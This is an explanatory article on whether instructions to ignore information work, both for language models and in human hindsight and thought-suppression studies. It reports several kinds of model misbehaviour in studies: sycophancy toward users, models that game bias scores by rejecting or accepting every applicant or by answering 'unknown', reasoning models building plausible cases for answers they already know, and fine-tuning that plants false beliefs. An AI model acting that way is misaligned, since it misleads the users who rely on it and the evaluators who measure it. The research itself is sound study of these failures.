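These findings don't contradict the earlier results from Claude 2.0. In both experiments, instructions mostly reduced the differences between groups. Tamkin and colleagues did not measure how far Claude 2.0's answers were from blinded ones, and Christian and Mazor tested short sentences instead of the paragraph about a technical quirk. The paragraph may have worked better, or it too may have moved individual decisions in ways that the discrimination score could not detect.

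### Telling a model not to take the user's side

Overcorrection is easier to see with sycophancy, which usually pushes a model towards the user, than with race and gender, which can influence it in different directions from one scenario to the next. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, including one between roommates over whether to wash the dishes immediately or leave them to soak. Every prompt contained both people's accounts in full. The researchers changed only which account the user claimed as their own and which one came first.

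Qwen favoured the user's side in all 60 disputes, by an average of 16.10 in log-odds. Its average lean stayed above 11 whatever the instruction, which makes *r* at least 0.68. GPT-4.1 started with an average lean of 9.34, although it already leaned against the user in a minority of disputes. The researchers gave it three instructions:

- When told to ignore the fact that one party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know which party that was, GPT-4.1 still leaned towards the user by between 2.5 and 6.6. *r* is between about 0.27 and 0.71, which is partial correction.
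- When told not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favour, it leaned against the user by 5.94, the overcorrection described earlier.

GPT-4.1 overcorrected when a user told it not to be sycophantic. On average, it judged the user less favorably than it would have if they had been an anonymous party to the dispute. This instruction was also the only one that specified the likely direction of the model's bias.

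### Equal treatment by rejecting everyone

A model can remove the differences between groups without basing its decisions on merit. Nguyen and Tan (2025) showed this in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, using invented applicants for jobs and university places. Each profile listed qualifications and a name that suggested the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White, but did not state their race. They tested two small models from 2024, Google's Gemma 2B Instruct and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B Instruct.

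Their bias score measures how much a model's decisions vary when only the race suggested by the name changes. For each set of qualifications, they took the standard deviation of the four decisions, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, then averaged across sets and multiplied by 100. A set contributes 0 if all four decisions agree, about 43 if one differs from the other three, and 50 if they split evenly.

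They added different fairness sentences to the end of the hiring prompt:

| Added sentence | Gemma: bias score | Gemma: change in acceptance rate | Llama: bias score | Llama: change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.55 | | 26.79 | |
| Do not discriminate | 20.34 | −20 points | 1.79 | +30 points |
| Do not discriminate, as it is illegal and unethical | 20.63 | −36 points | 1.30 | +30 points |
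| Affirmative action should have no bearing | 0.00 | −64 points | 0.65 | +30 points |
| It is very important that race has no influence | 0.00 | −64 points | 0.60 | +30 points |

Gemma's original score of 8.55 means that the name affected the decision for 17% to 20% of the profiles. After the simple request not to discriminate, that share rose to 41% to 47%. A model that never saw the names would score zero, so *r* is about 2.4, which is a clear backfire. The request also made Gemma stricter, which may have turned safe applicants into borderline ones whose names could then decide the outcome. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Gemma gave race more weight.

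The zeros in the table are misleading. Gemma originally accepted 64% of applicants, so a fall of 64 points means it rejected everyone. Llama got its low scores by accepting almost everyone. Both models therefore have near-perfect bias scores even though they stopped distinguishing between strong and weak candidates. University admissions produced similar failures, except that one sentence about affirmative action raised Llama's bias score from 14.20 to 16.52 while also making it accept many more people.

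A model can also avoid bias by declining to answer. In *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Some questions contain the answer, while others give too little information, so the right answer is "unknown". A good fairness prompt would make the model answer "unknown" more often only when the information is missing.

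The tested prompts often had that effect on both kinds of question. When the text contained the answer, one prompt cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct answers from 89% to 53%, and Mistral-7B-Instruct's from 77% to 17%. Most of the lost answers became "unknown". The standard bias score for such questions leaves out "unknown" answers, so it can improve simply because the model answers fewer questions.

Yang and colleagues then removed the "unknown" option. Mistral still answered only 66% of these questions correctly with the prompt, compared with 88% without it, so evasion doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) also found that no prompting strategy reduced bias consistently across models.

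Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B are very small by late-2026 standards, and GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mistral-7B date from 2023 or earlier. Small models often follow instructions poorly, and a model that rejects every applicant when the prompt adds a sentence about fairness has probably misunderstood the task. These results are therefore better evidence about how to measure fairness than about what a current model would do.

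### A warning that sometimes works

Companies often use one model to grade another's work, and the grader's prompt may include a score from an earlier round. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether that score acts as an anchor. They asked eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, to grade 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5.

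The researchers used three versions of each prompt. The plain version contained the task, the text and the grading criteria. The second also said that the text was a revision. The full version added the attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random between 0 and 3.99. A text needed at least 4 to pass, so the invented score always implied that an earlier judge had failed it.

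Compared with the plain version, the full version lowered the average grade in seven of the eight models. The drop was 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. The average grade fell by 0.25 for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and barely changed for the larger Llama-3.3-70B, but it fell more for Claude and GPT-4.1, so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to influence.

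The models were not told that the earlier scores were random. A genuine low score from a competent judge would be some evidence that a text was weak, just as a recording made without a warrant is evidence of guilt. The error is using the score when the task is to judge the text independently.

The researchers tested a warning only on GPT-4.1 and only with one text, a summary. The warning told the model to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision data, and not to let them influence its judgement. The earlier scores lowered the summary's grade by 0.429 without the warning and by 0.457 with it. The drop was larger still, at 0.633, when the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step.

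However, the warning raised grades even when there was no earlier score to disregard. With no earlier score in the prompt, GPT-4.1 gave the summary 4.245 without the warning and 4.500 with it. With an earlier score, the grades were 3.817 and 4.043, respectively. The warning therefore brought the grade closer to 4.245, but it did not shrink the gap that the earlier score created.

This is a partial success or a slight backfire, depending on the baseline. Measured against the plain prompt, *r* is 0.47, because about half of the original distance remains. Between two judges who both received the warning, only one of whom saw the earlier score, the gap is 1.07 times as large as it was without the warning. The first figure is more useful to someone who only wants the grade a blinded judge would have given, but the second is a better test of whether the model disregarded the score.

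Without the warning, each additional point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new grade by 0.27 on average. With the warning, the size of the earlier score made almost no difference, but GPT-4.1 still gave lower grades when it saw an earlier score than when it saw none. It may have stopped using the number while still treating the text as something that had already failed, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

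The warning worked better on a practical task. GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories by whether they complied with the rules, and people had already labelled the messages correctly. In one test of 219 messages, adding a wrong label to each prompt, presented as an earlier judge's, lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt included a wrong label.

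Another test used 222 messages that an older model had misclassified. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the errors when it wasn't shown the old label, but only 11.3% when it was. Adding the warning raised the figure to 22.5% with the label and 29.7% without it, so the label still reduced corrections somewhat even with the warning.

The two ways of calculating the remaining influence give these results:

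| Test of the warning on GPT-4.1 | Compared with the plain prompt | Compared with the warning but no label or score |
|---|---|---|
| Grading a summary | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| Accuracy when shown a wrong label | 0.24 | 0 |
| Correcting an earlier error | −0.09 | 0.70 |

On the classification task, the warning reduced the influence of the earlier label by either calculation, which is good evidence that an instruction to disregard information can help. With the warning, GPT-4.1 still switched to the wrong label on 4% of the messages it had classified correctly when no label was shown, compared with 10% without the warning. Improvements in other answers offset these losses, but the sample is small enough that the label could still reduce accuracy by up to five percentage points even with the warning.

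An instruction to ignore something may work better when the material itself determines the answer. A message either contains prohibited content or it doesn't, but two reasonable judges might give the same summary a 4 and a 4.5. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026) seems to support this idea. The researchers took answers to maths, programming and essay questions, made versions with grammatical errors, slang or non-native phrasing, and had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B grade them with explicit instructions not to penalise writing style.

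Llama graded informal essays an average of 1.90 points lower out of 10, and Qwen graded them 1.20 points lower. In maths and programming, no change of style lowered grades by an average of more than 0.4 points. But Jadhav and colleagues never ran the test without the instruction. Style may affect a model's grades less when it is checking an equation, so the instruction may have had little to correct. The anchoring experiment is consistent with this explanation. Before any warning was added, earlier scores lowered grades for code reviews by only 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of text.

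### What has changed in newer models

Some biases that older instructions were meant to correct are now small even without those instructions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) measured how often thirteen models approved otherwise matched male and female job applicants, without telling the models to ignore gender. GPT-3.5-Turbo favoured men by 1.9 percentage points. Ten of the other models favoured women, by between 0.2 and 5.8 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear difference. Narrowing such small gaps would bring little benefit, and an instruction to ignore gender could still do harm by shifting everybody's result.

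The three studies below tested related instructions on models from 2026, but they don't repeat Christian and Mazor's comparison of every decision about a person with its blinded version. Two of them concern the user's opinions. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) asked six models yes-or-no questions about controversial topics. They added a remark from the user suggesting either yes or no, and measured how much the remark's direction affected the answers.

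Bhalla and Gligorić then told the models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence the answer. This reduced but did not eliminate sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, and it made Meta's Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. The instruction was least effective when the user sounded certain, which is also when the models were most likely to defer to the user. The models had to answer in one word, as in Christian and Mazor's experiments. When Bhalla and Gligorić kept the instruction but had the models work through five reasoning steps before answering, with ten worked examples to follow, the influence of the user's remark fell to nearly zero in most models.

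An instruction can also make a model disregard too much. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. Each prompt contained an exam question and a suggested answer, attributed either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. Half of the suggestions were wrong answers to questions the model could already answer correctly, and half were right answers to questions it had got wrong.

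The researchers added instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user. These made the models less likely to adopt the user's suggestions, but also less likely to adopt those from the trustworthy source. The two reductions were closely correlated (0.87). The models should have become more selective, but they became less receptive to suggestions in general.

Comparing models only by how often they agree with the user would also favor a model that ignores good evidence. Without any instruction, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, so its lower agreement with the user isn't enough to show that it is less sycophantic.

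*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tests an instruction to disregard a person's description, using a guessing game with two urns, one containing mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model sees one chip drawn from an urn, and another participant then reports the colour of a second chip from the same urn. The model must estimate how reliable this participant is before using the report to guess which urn the chips came from.

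In this game, we can calculate exactly how much a report should change the probability of each urn. Suppose that 70% of the chips in one urn are red and 70% in the other are blue, and that both urns are equally likely. A report of a red chip from a participant who is right 80% of the time should raise the probability of the red urn from 50% to 62%. If the model rates the participant as 50% reliable, no better than a coin toss, the report should leave the probability at 50%. The participants in the experiment were right 80% of the time, but the models were not told this.

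The researchers varied only how the prompt described the participant. At its higher reasoning setting, Luna discarded the reports of 46% of participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white by rating their reliability at exactly 50%. It often justified this by saying that it was not taking race into account. When it did assess participants, it trusted those described as Black slightly more, rating them 85% reliable compared with 81% for those described as white. More reasoning widened the gap in discarded reports. Opus 5 never discarded a report in 1,320 sessions.

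Arnold and colleagues then told Luna to treat the description as irrelevant and to assess the participant as it would anyone else. With this instruction, Luna discarded between 63% and 93% of the reports from each group, compared with 31% of all reports without it. Both results come from Luna's lower reasoning setting, where the researchers tested such remedies.

The affected groups included participants with no description. For them, the prompt contained nothing to disregard, so the instruction could not have removed any bias. It only made the model discard useful reports, much as the warning about earlier scores changed GPT-4.1's grades even when there was no earlier score.

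## Can people or models reason as if they did not know something?

The instruction that produced the largest errors in Christian and Mazor's tests asked the model what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender. Judges have to simulate ignorance in a similar way when they decide whether somebody should have foreseen a disaster, because they already know that it happened. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public of an earthquake that killed 300 people. Bernstein and colleagues (2016) suggest in *Looking Backward and Forward* that knowing about the earthquake led the court to overestimate what the group should have known. An appeal court later acquitted the scientists.

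### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is people's tendency to see an event as more predictable once they know it happened. Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight* reported the founding experiments. Students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. Some students read only the description. Others also read a sentence stating how the event had ended, but Fischhoff gave different groups different endings, so most were false.

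Students who didn't know the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57%. A false report of a Gurkha victory raised the estimate for that outcome from 21% to 38%. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 such comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

If the Gurkhas won, they were probably stronger than the description suggested, so a historian would be right to give them a higher chance of winning. Fischhoff's second experiment removes this justification. Another 80 students read an ending and were told to "answer as you would have had you not known what happened". On average, their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who didn't know the ending. The share of the influence that remains after the instruction, *r*, is therefore about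 0.85.

These averages combine two descriptions of historical events with two of people in psychotherapy, and the results differed between them. Fischhoff's published figures imply that the instruction cut the outcome's influence from about 11 points to 5 for the historical events. For the therapy cases, the influence was 10.5 points without the instruction and about 13 with it, which would be a backfire. But most of the groups had 20 students or fewer, and the instructed students came from a separate experiment, so the difference may be due to chance.

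Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The description of the war mentioned that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who were not told how the war ended rated this fact 4.3, and those who read that the British had won rated it 5.8. Students who were told the ending but had to answer as if they did not know it showed the same kind of shift, because they believed they would have noticed the telling details anyway.

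People also misremember their actual predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

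Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found the bias again. Its average size was 0.60 standard deviations, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a public record of replications. That page also lists two failed replications. One is *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), who tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the ending and those who didn't. The effect across all their comparisons was only 0.12 standard deviations.

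Other designs also show hindsight bias. Chen and colleagues repeated a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations. By 2012 more than 800 papers had discussed the bias, in settings from medical diagnosis to labour disputes. The figure of 0.85 for *r* is much less secure, because it comes from comparing two experiments with small groups. Repeating only the second experiment cannot check it, because nobody in that experiment both learned the ending and was free to use it.

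Warning people about hindsight bias doesn't seem to help much. *I knew it all along* describes a 1977 experiment in which Fischhoff told participants about the bias and instructed them to avoid it, but they still showed it.

### The curse of knowledge

In a third experiment, Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess the answers of other students who had not known the ending. Most of the 94 had read an ending themselves. On average, their guesses for the outcome they had read were 8.7 points higher than those of the students who had read no ending. This was nearly the same error as when people tried to answer as if they did not know the ending themselves.

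Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, gave this problem its name, which they credit to Robin Hogarth. Economists had generally assumed that well-informed people can work out what less informed people think, so that extra information can only help them. Camerer and colleagues instead describe a person's guess about somebody less informed as a weighted average:

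estimate = *w* × informed view + (1 − *w*) × uninformed view

Suppose you have read a company's unpublished accounts and think there is a 70% chance that its shares will rise. Someone who hasn't seen the accounts would say 30%. If your *w* is 0.4, you will guess that this person would say 46%, which is 0.4 × 70 plus 0.6 × 30. With a *w* of 0 you would guess correctly, and with a *w* of 1 you would assume that everybody knows what you know. Rearranging the formula gives

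*w* = (estimate − uninformed view) / (informed view − uninformed view)

which is the same calculation as *r*. For Fischhoff's students, *w* was therefore about 0.85 when they tried to recover their own uninformed view and 0.81 when they guessed at other people's.

Camerer and colleagues measured *w* in a market where the bias cost people money. First, 51 business students predicted the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from reports written in January of that year. Two months later, the researchers showed the same reports, with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, to two groups of nine students. These students traded assets that each paid out the original 51 students' average prediction. The actual earnings did not affect an asset's value, so anyone who let them influence a price stood to lose money.

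Prices settled between the first group's predictions and the actual earnings, so *w* was above 0 and below 1. Another 32 students knew the actual earnings and guessed the first group's predictions without trading. They showed about twice as much bias as the traders, even when they learned the right answer after each guess. Paying them a dollar for each accurate guess did not remove the bias. Without an unpaid group for comparison, the researchers could not tell whether payment reduced it. Students who did not know the actual earnings guessed the same predictions without any consistent bias, so knowing the earnings caused the error.

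The market may have reduced bias because the less biased students traded more. Those with less bias than the median trader made about 56% of the bids, offers and acceptances. Camerer and colleagues describe this effect as small, so it may not explain the whole reduction.

A later demonstration of the curse of knowledge has proved hard to replicate. In 2007 Susan Birch and Paul Bloom told adults a story about a girl who puts her violin in one of several containers and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another container and then rearranges all the containers. Participants estimated the probability that the girl would look first in each container when she returned. Those who knew which container held the violin gave it a higher probability than those who did not, but only when it now stood where the girl had left her violin. When Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt repeated the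 experiment with larger samples in 2014, they could not reliably reproduce the result, and they estimated that any real effect was much smaller than the one first reported.

The curse of knowledge may be weaker in Birch and Bloom's task because participants can easily work out that a girl who doesn't know her violin was moved will look where she left it. Fischhoff's students had no simple rule for working out what they would have thought about an obscure war.

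### Acting out ignorance

People can also be good at behaving as if they didn't know something. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) had 1,001 adults play online versions of either Battleship, where players search a grid for hidden ships, or Hangman, where they guess a hidden word letter by letter. Each person played five normal games and five in which the answer stayed on the screen and they earned points for playing as they would have without it.

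Nobody in the experiment saw the answer and was free to use it, but we can work out how such a person would play. The three ships covered seven squares, so a Battleship player would need seven clicks, and a Hangman player would never guess a wrong letter. Using these figures for the uninstructed judgement gives:

| | Normal game | Pretending | Free use of the answer | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship: clicks to find all ships | 15.94 | 16.11 | 7 | −0.02 |
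| Hangman: wrong letters | 1.94 | 2.80 | 0 | −0.44 |

When pretending not to know where the ships were, Battleship players performed almost the same as they normally did, although the figures exclude 20 people who went straight to the ships and so didn't pretend at all. Hangman players overcorrected, making nearly one more mistake per game when they pretended not to know the word than when they really did not know it.

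Players who were pretending resembled real players in more than the length of their games. Those pretending not to know a Hangman word made more mistakes on words that really were harder to guess, with a correlation of 0.97. When Battleship players took over a half-finished game, the pretenders tended to click on the same squares as the others, and even their misses were sensible guesses given what they were supposed to know. They also took longer over uncertain decisions, as real players do. Other participants who watched replays could not tell which players were pretending.

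When Mazor and colleagues analysed the games statistically, they found that the pretenders made less sensible guesses than genuine players and overacted some of their behaviour. The pretenders seem to have relied on a simplified idea of how they play. So even if their average results match those of genuine players, that doesn't mean they made each decision as they would have if they really hadn't known.

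The players might instead have ignored the marked answer and played the game, which would not require them to imagine not knowing it. Mazor and colleagues cannot fully rule this out, but it would not explain why the players overacted.

These games give people several advantages that Fischhoff's students lacked. The board or the row of letters shows what an uninformed player would know at every step, and people have played enough such games to remember what not knowing is like. Also, learning where a ship is doesn't change what an empty square means, whereas learning that the British won a war changes how a reader understands almost everything that came before.

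### Why an earlier view is hard to recover

Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that people immediately combine an outcome with everything else they know about the event. They can then no longer return to their earlier view, and have to rebuild it from knowledge that includes the outcome. This explains why the outcome also changed how relevant individual facts seemed, and why people were largely unaware of its influence.

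*Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a later finding that supports this account. Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023) had people estimate the values of various objects, then taught them some of the true values. People's memories of their original estimates shifted towards the truth, even for objects in the same domain whose values they had not learned. Anchoring cannot easily explain the shift for those objects, because nobody had told people their values. We would expect it if people had learned something general and then used it to reconstruct their estimates.

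Another explanation for hindsight bias is that a known outcome comes to seem inevitable, which Fischhoff called "creeping determinism". The feeling must usually be mild, since only 2.1% of the students who learned an outcome said it had been certain. The explanation also doesn't apply well to facts such as a city's population. People show hindsight bias about these too, although no event took place that could have turned out differently. Inevitability may be better understood as one form of the bias than as its cause.

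Ease of recall may also contribute, because reasons for what happened come to mind more readily than reasons against it. Camerer and colleagues give an example from their experiment, in which the report on a company called Diamond Shamrock mentioned that an acquisition had cut its 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and would matter less in 1980. Earnings then rose by nearly 30 cents a share, from $3.37 to $3.66. A student who knows about the rise will see the remark as an obvious clue and may assume that every reader noticed it.

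These explanations can all be partly right, and the Diamond Shamrock example fits both the first and the third. The experiments give less support to the idea that people exaggerate their foresight to look clever. Fischhoff's students credited strangers with almost as much foresight as themselves, and Camerer's traders kept the bias even though it cost them money.

Training changes a language model's weights but reading a prompt does not, so an outcome mentioned in a prompt can't rebuild the model's memory in this way. A model trained on several years of news has no record of what it would have predicted before those years.

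### Models forecasting events they already know about

Researchers would like models to simulate ignorance because it would make their forecasting much easier to test. Researchers have to wait to score a model's forecasts about next year. They could score a forecast of a past election immediately, but the model has probably learned the result. An obvious solution is to tell the model to use only what people knew before the election.

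Li and colleagues set a cutoff of January 2023 for nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments on the website Metaculus. The answers to 201 of them became known before any model's training data ended, and the answers to the other 276 became known after every model's training data had ended.

The researchers scored each forecast by its Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability the model gave and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The models did better on the questions whose answers they had probably seen than on the other questions. If the instruction had worked, they would have scored about the same on both sets, but it removed only 48% of the advantage.

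The instruction removed 91% of the advantage on business questions, where it worked best, and 33% on politics and geopolitics, where it worked worst. Li and colleagues suspect that heavily reported events such as elections are harder for a model to set aside. For example, when asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100%. It explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the new membership, but they had not done so by January 2023.

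The models rarely referred to later events in their written reasoning, but doing so less often did not mean they simulated ignorance better. Three of the nine models had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. When asked for written reasoning, these three avoided any reference to later events in 98.8% of their texts, compared with 98.2% for the other six, and made fewer logical errors. But their scores improved by 0.097 when they had probably seen the answer, compared with 0.067 for the others.

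Li and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers has taught reasoning models to build plausible arguments for conclusions they already have. That would explain the clean texts, but the scores alone don't prove it. A model that forecasts well may simply have learned more about past events, and so have a bigger advantage to give up.

To check whether the later questions were harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions about the last three months of 2024, which fell after GPT-5.1's training data ended but before DeepSeek-V3.2's did. GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 and DeepSeek scored 0.136, where lower is better. On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, at 0.23 compared with 0.21, so it was not the better forecaster in general. Each model's scores also worsened sharply at the end of its own training data rather than on a common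 date.

Judging by human forecasters' scores, the earlier and later questions were about equally hard. In the first two weeks after each question opened, when people could not know the answer, their predictions scored an average of 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones.

### How the remaining 52% relates to *w*

The remaining 52% is based on accuracy, while *w* describes stated probabilities, so *w* need not be 0.52. Li and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares each error. Suppose an informed model would give 90% to an event that happened, and an uninformed one 50%. Their Brier scores would be 0.01 and 0.25. A model with a *w* of 0.5 would give 70% and score 0.09, which keeps two thirds of the informed model's advantage. Keeping 52% of the advantage requires a forecast of only about 65%, so *w* would be about 0.37.

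The conversion would give a different figure with other probabilities. Li and colleagues also took their uninformed view from different questions, so we can't calculate *w* for any single forecast. We can say only that the models, like Fischhoff's students, corrected part of the way. The percentages don't show whether people or models were better at it.

Accuracy has another weakness as a test of ignorance. A model that answered 50% to every question would score 0.25, very close to the models' average of 0.24 on questions they really couldn't have seen. It would seem to simulate ignorance almost perfectly without forecasting anything. A faithful simulation would need to match the uninformed forecasts question by question, much as Christian and Mazor compared each decision with its own baseline.

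### When the forgotten event has consequences

A model may be able to withhold a fact and still use what follows from it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested this by giving models an imaginary date on which their knowledge ended. They asked about three kinds of change:

- Facts, such as who was the US president in 2022.
- Meanings of words, such as "TikTok" before the app existed.
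- Consequences of an event that the model should not know about. For example, a model whose knowledge ends in 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because it cannot know that the pandemic will delay them until 2021.

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B succeeded on about 82.5% of the facts and 70% of the word meanings, but only 19.2% of the consequences. The questions about consequences did not mention what had caused the change, such as the pandemic, so the models had to infer that it was relevant.

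Reasoning models did far better on the hardest questions. Each range below covers two versions of the instruction:

| Model | Facts | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86–87% | 14–20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76–82% | 13–15% |
| OpenAI o3 | 89–90% | 48–53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84–85% | 70–72% |

This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose reasoning models had the larger gaps, but a difference between the tasks could explain it. A model can reach "2020" by arguing that the Olympics take place every four years and that nothing before 2018 suggests a delay. It has no such argument for exactly how uncertain it should be about an election. Reasoning could therefore help a model work out what answer it would give without the later information, but not how confident it would be. The games and historical descriptions given to people may differ in a similar way.

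Gao and colleagues also set an easier standard. For facts and consequences, the model chose between two answers, so it could not partly correct or overcorrect. For word meanings, any movement towards the older definition counted as a success, so a 70% success rate on word meanings doesn't mean that the models forgot 70% of the newer ones.

Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026, which reason at greater length. These models may find more of the hidden consequences, but they were also trained on more information about recent events.

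### False claims that survive a warning

In the experiments above, models were asked to set aside something true that they had learned in training. In 2026 researchers tested whether a model can learn about a false claim without coming to accept it. They wrote documents reporting, for example, that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and surrounded the reports with clear statements that the story was invented. They then took trained models and trained them further on these documents, a process called fine-tuning.

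Qwen3.5-397B, the model in the main experiment, treated the six invented claims as true in 2.5% of its answers before the extra training on documents with warnings, and in 88.6% afterwards. Training on the same documents without warnings raised the figure to 92.4%, so the warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase. The researchers call this negation neglect. They also found it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1, and it persisted when they put a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim.

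The warnings worked much better when the model read the same documents in a prompt, without any extra training. It then treated the claims as true 15.3% of the time. A model can evidently recognize that a document is labeled false and still absorb its claims when trained on it.

The result depended heavily on the wording. Documents that named the real winner reduced the figure to 39.9%. When the denial was part of the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", the model mostly learned that the claim was false. It treated the two claims tested this way as true 0% and 7% of the time.

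A further experiment suggests that training favours the simpler solution, which is to accept the claim. The researchers trained a smaller model simultaneously on the documents with warnings and on answers to 150 questions about the claim. The answers either denied the claim or did not mention it. The model learned to predict the documents while rejecting the claim. But when the researchers dropped the answers and continued training on the documents alone, the model soon began to accept the claim again.

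Negation neglect shows that a label attached to information during training may not stay attached to it. This could make simulated ignorance harder, since a model that has to leave out everything after a certain date must distinguish later information from earlier. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest that missing dates in the training data may explain some of their models' failures. Negation neglect is not itself a failure to follow a disregard instruction, though, because the warnings describe a claim and do not ask the model to do anything.

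The 7% result was for a claim about an invented man called Brennan Holloway. The documents repeatedly said he was not a dentist, and the model denied that he was a dentist in open conversation. But it sometimes wrote "dentist" when it had to fill in a blank about his job, apparently because the denials had linked his name to the word. When the researchers repeated the training without teaching the model to predict words related to dentistry, the figure fell to 1.6%.

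## Does trying to suppress something bring it back?

People sometimes have the same trouble as the model that wrote "dentist". Someone who tries not to think about cigarettes, or about an operation next week, may find that the thought keeps returning and suspect that trying to suppress it is the cause. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1980s, and researchers have more recently looked for the same effect in language models.

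### The white bear and the red Volkswagen

Wegner, Schneider and colleagues reported the best-known experiments on this question in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987). In the first, 34 students at Trinity University in Texas sat alone and spoke their thoughts into a tape recorder for five minutes at a time. After a practice session, half of them had to try not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they said "white bear" or thought of one. For the next five minutes they had to try to think of it. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order.

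The table adds up the bell rings and spoken mentions, counting a ring and a mention that came together as one thought:

| Order of tasks | Thoughts while suppressing | Thoughts while trying to think of the bear |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed first | 6.3 | 22.1 |
| Suppressed second | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Both groups thought of the bear more than once a minute while trying not to. Once they were free to think of it, the group that had started by suppressing it thought of it about a third more often than the group that had not. They also rang the bell more often as the five minutes went on, whereas in every other period people rang it less often as they got bored or tired.

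In the recordings, many students said they would think about something else, then talked about whatever they could find. They usually kept the thought of the bear away while they were talking, but it returned when they finished a sentence and fell silent.

Wegner and colleagues suggested that these substitute thoughts caused the rebound. A student who looks at a light switch to avoid thinking of the bear forms a weak link between the two. After a few minutes, most of the room and many recent memories have become reminders of bears. Reactance, the resentment of restrictions, might explain some jurors' behaviour. It explains the rebound less well, because the students who had to think of the bear were also following an order and did not rebel against it to the same extent.

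If many substitutes create many reminders, a single substitute should create only one. In the second experiment, one group received an extra instruction to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the white bear came to mind. The results for the 49 students with usable recordings were:

| Group | Thoughts while suppressing | Thoughts while trying to think of the bear | Seconds spent on the bear in that period |
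|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed second | 4.1 | 15.5 | 65 |
| Suppressed first | 9.2 | 34.1 | 116 |
| Suppressed first, using the Volkswagen | 5.9 | 21.0 | 65 |

The rebound was larger this time, with more than twice as many thoughts of the bear after suppression. Thinking of the Volkswagen didn't reliably reduce thoughts of the bear during suppression, but it removed most of the rebound afterwards. With only 15 to 17 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller rebound in the Volkswagen group.

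People who mentioned the car more often went on to think about the bear slightly more, although the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. This result doesn't fit the explanation, because if thinking about the car prevents other reminders from forming, these people should have thought about the bear less.

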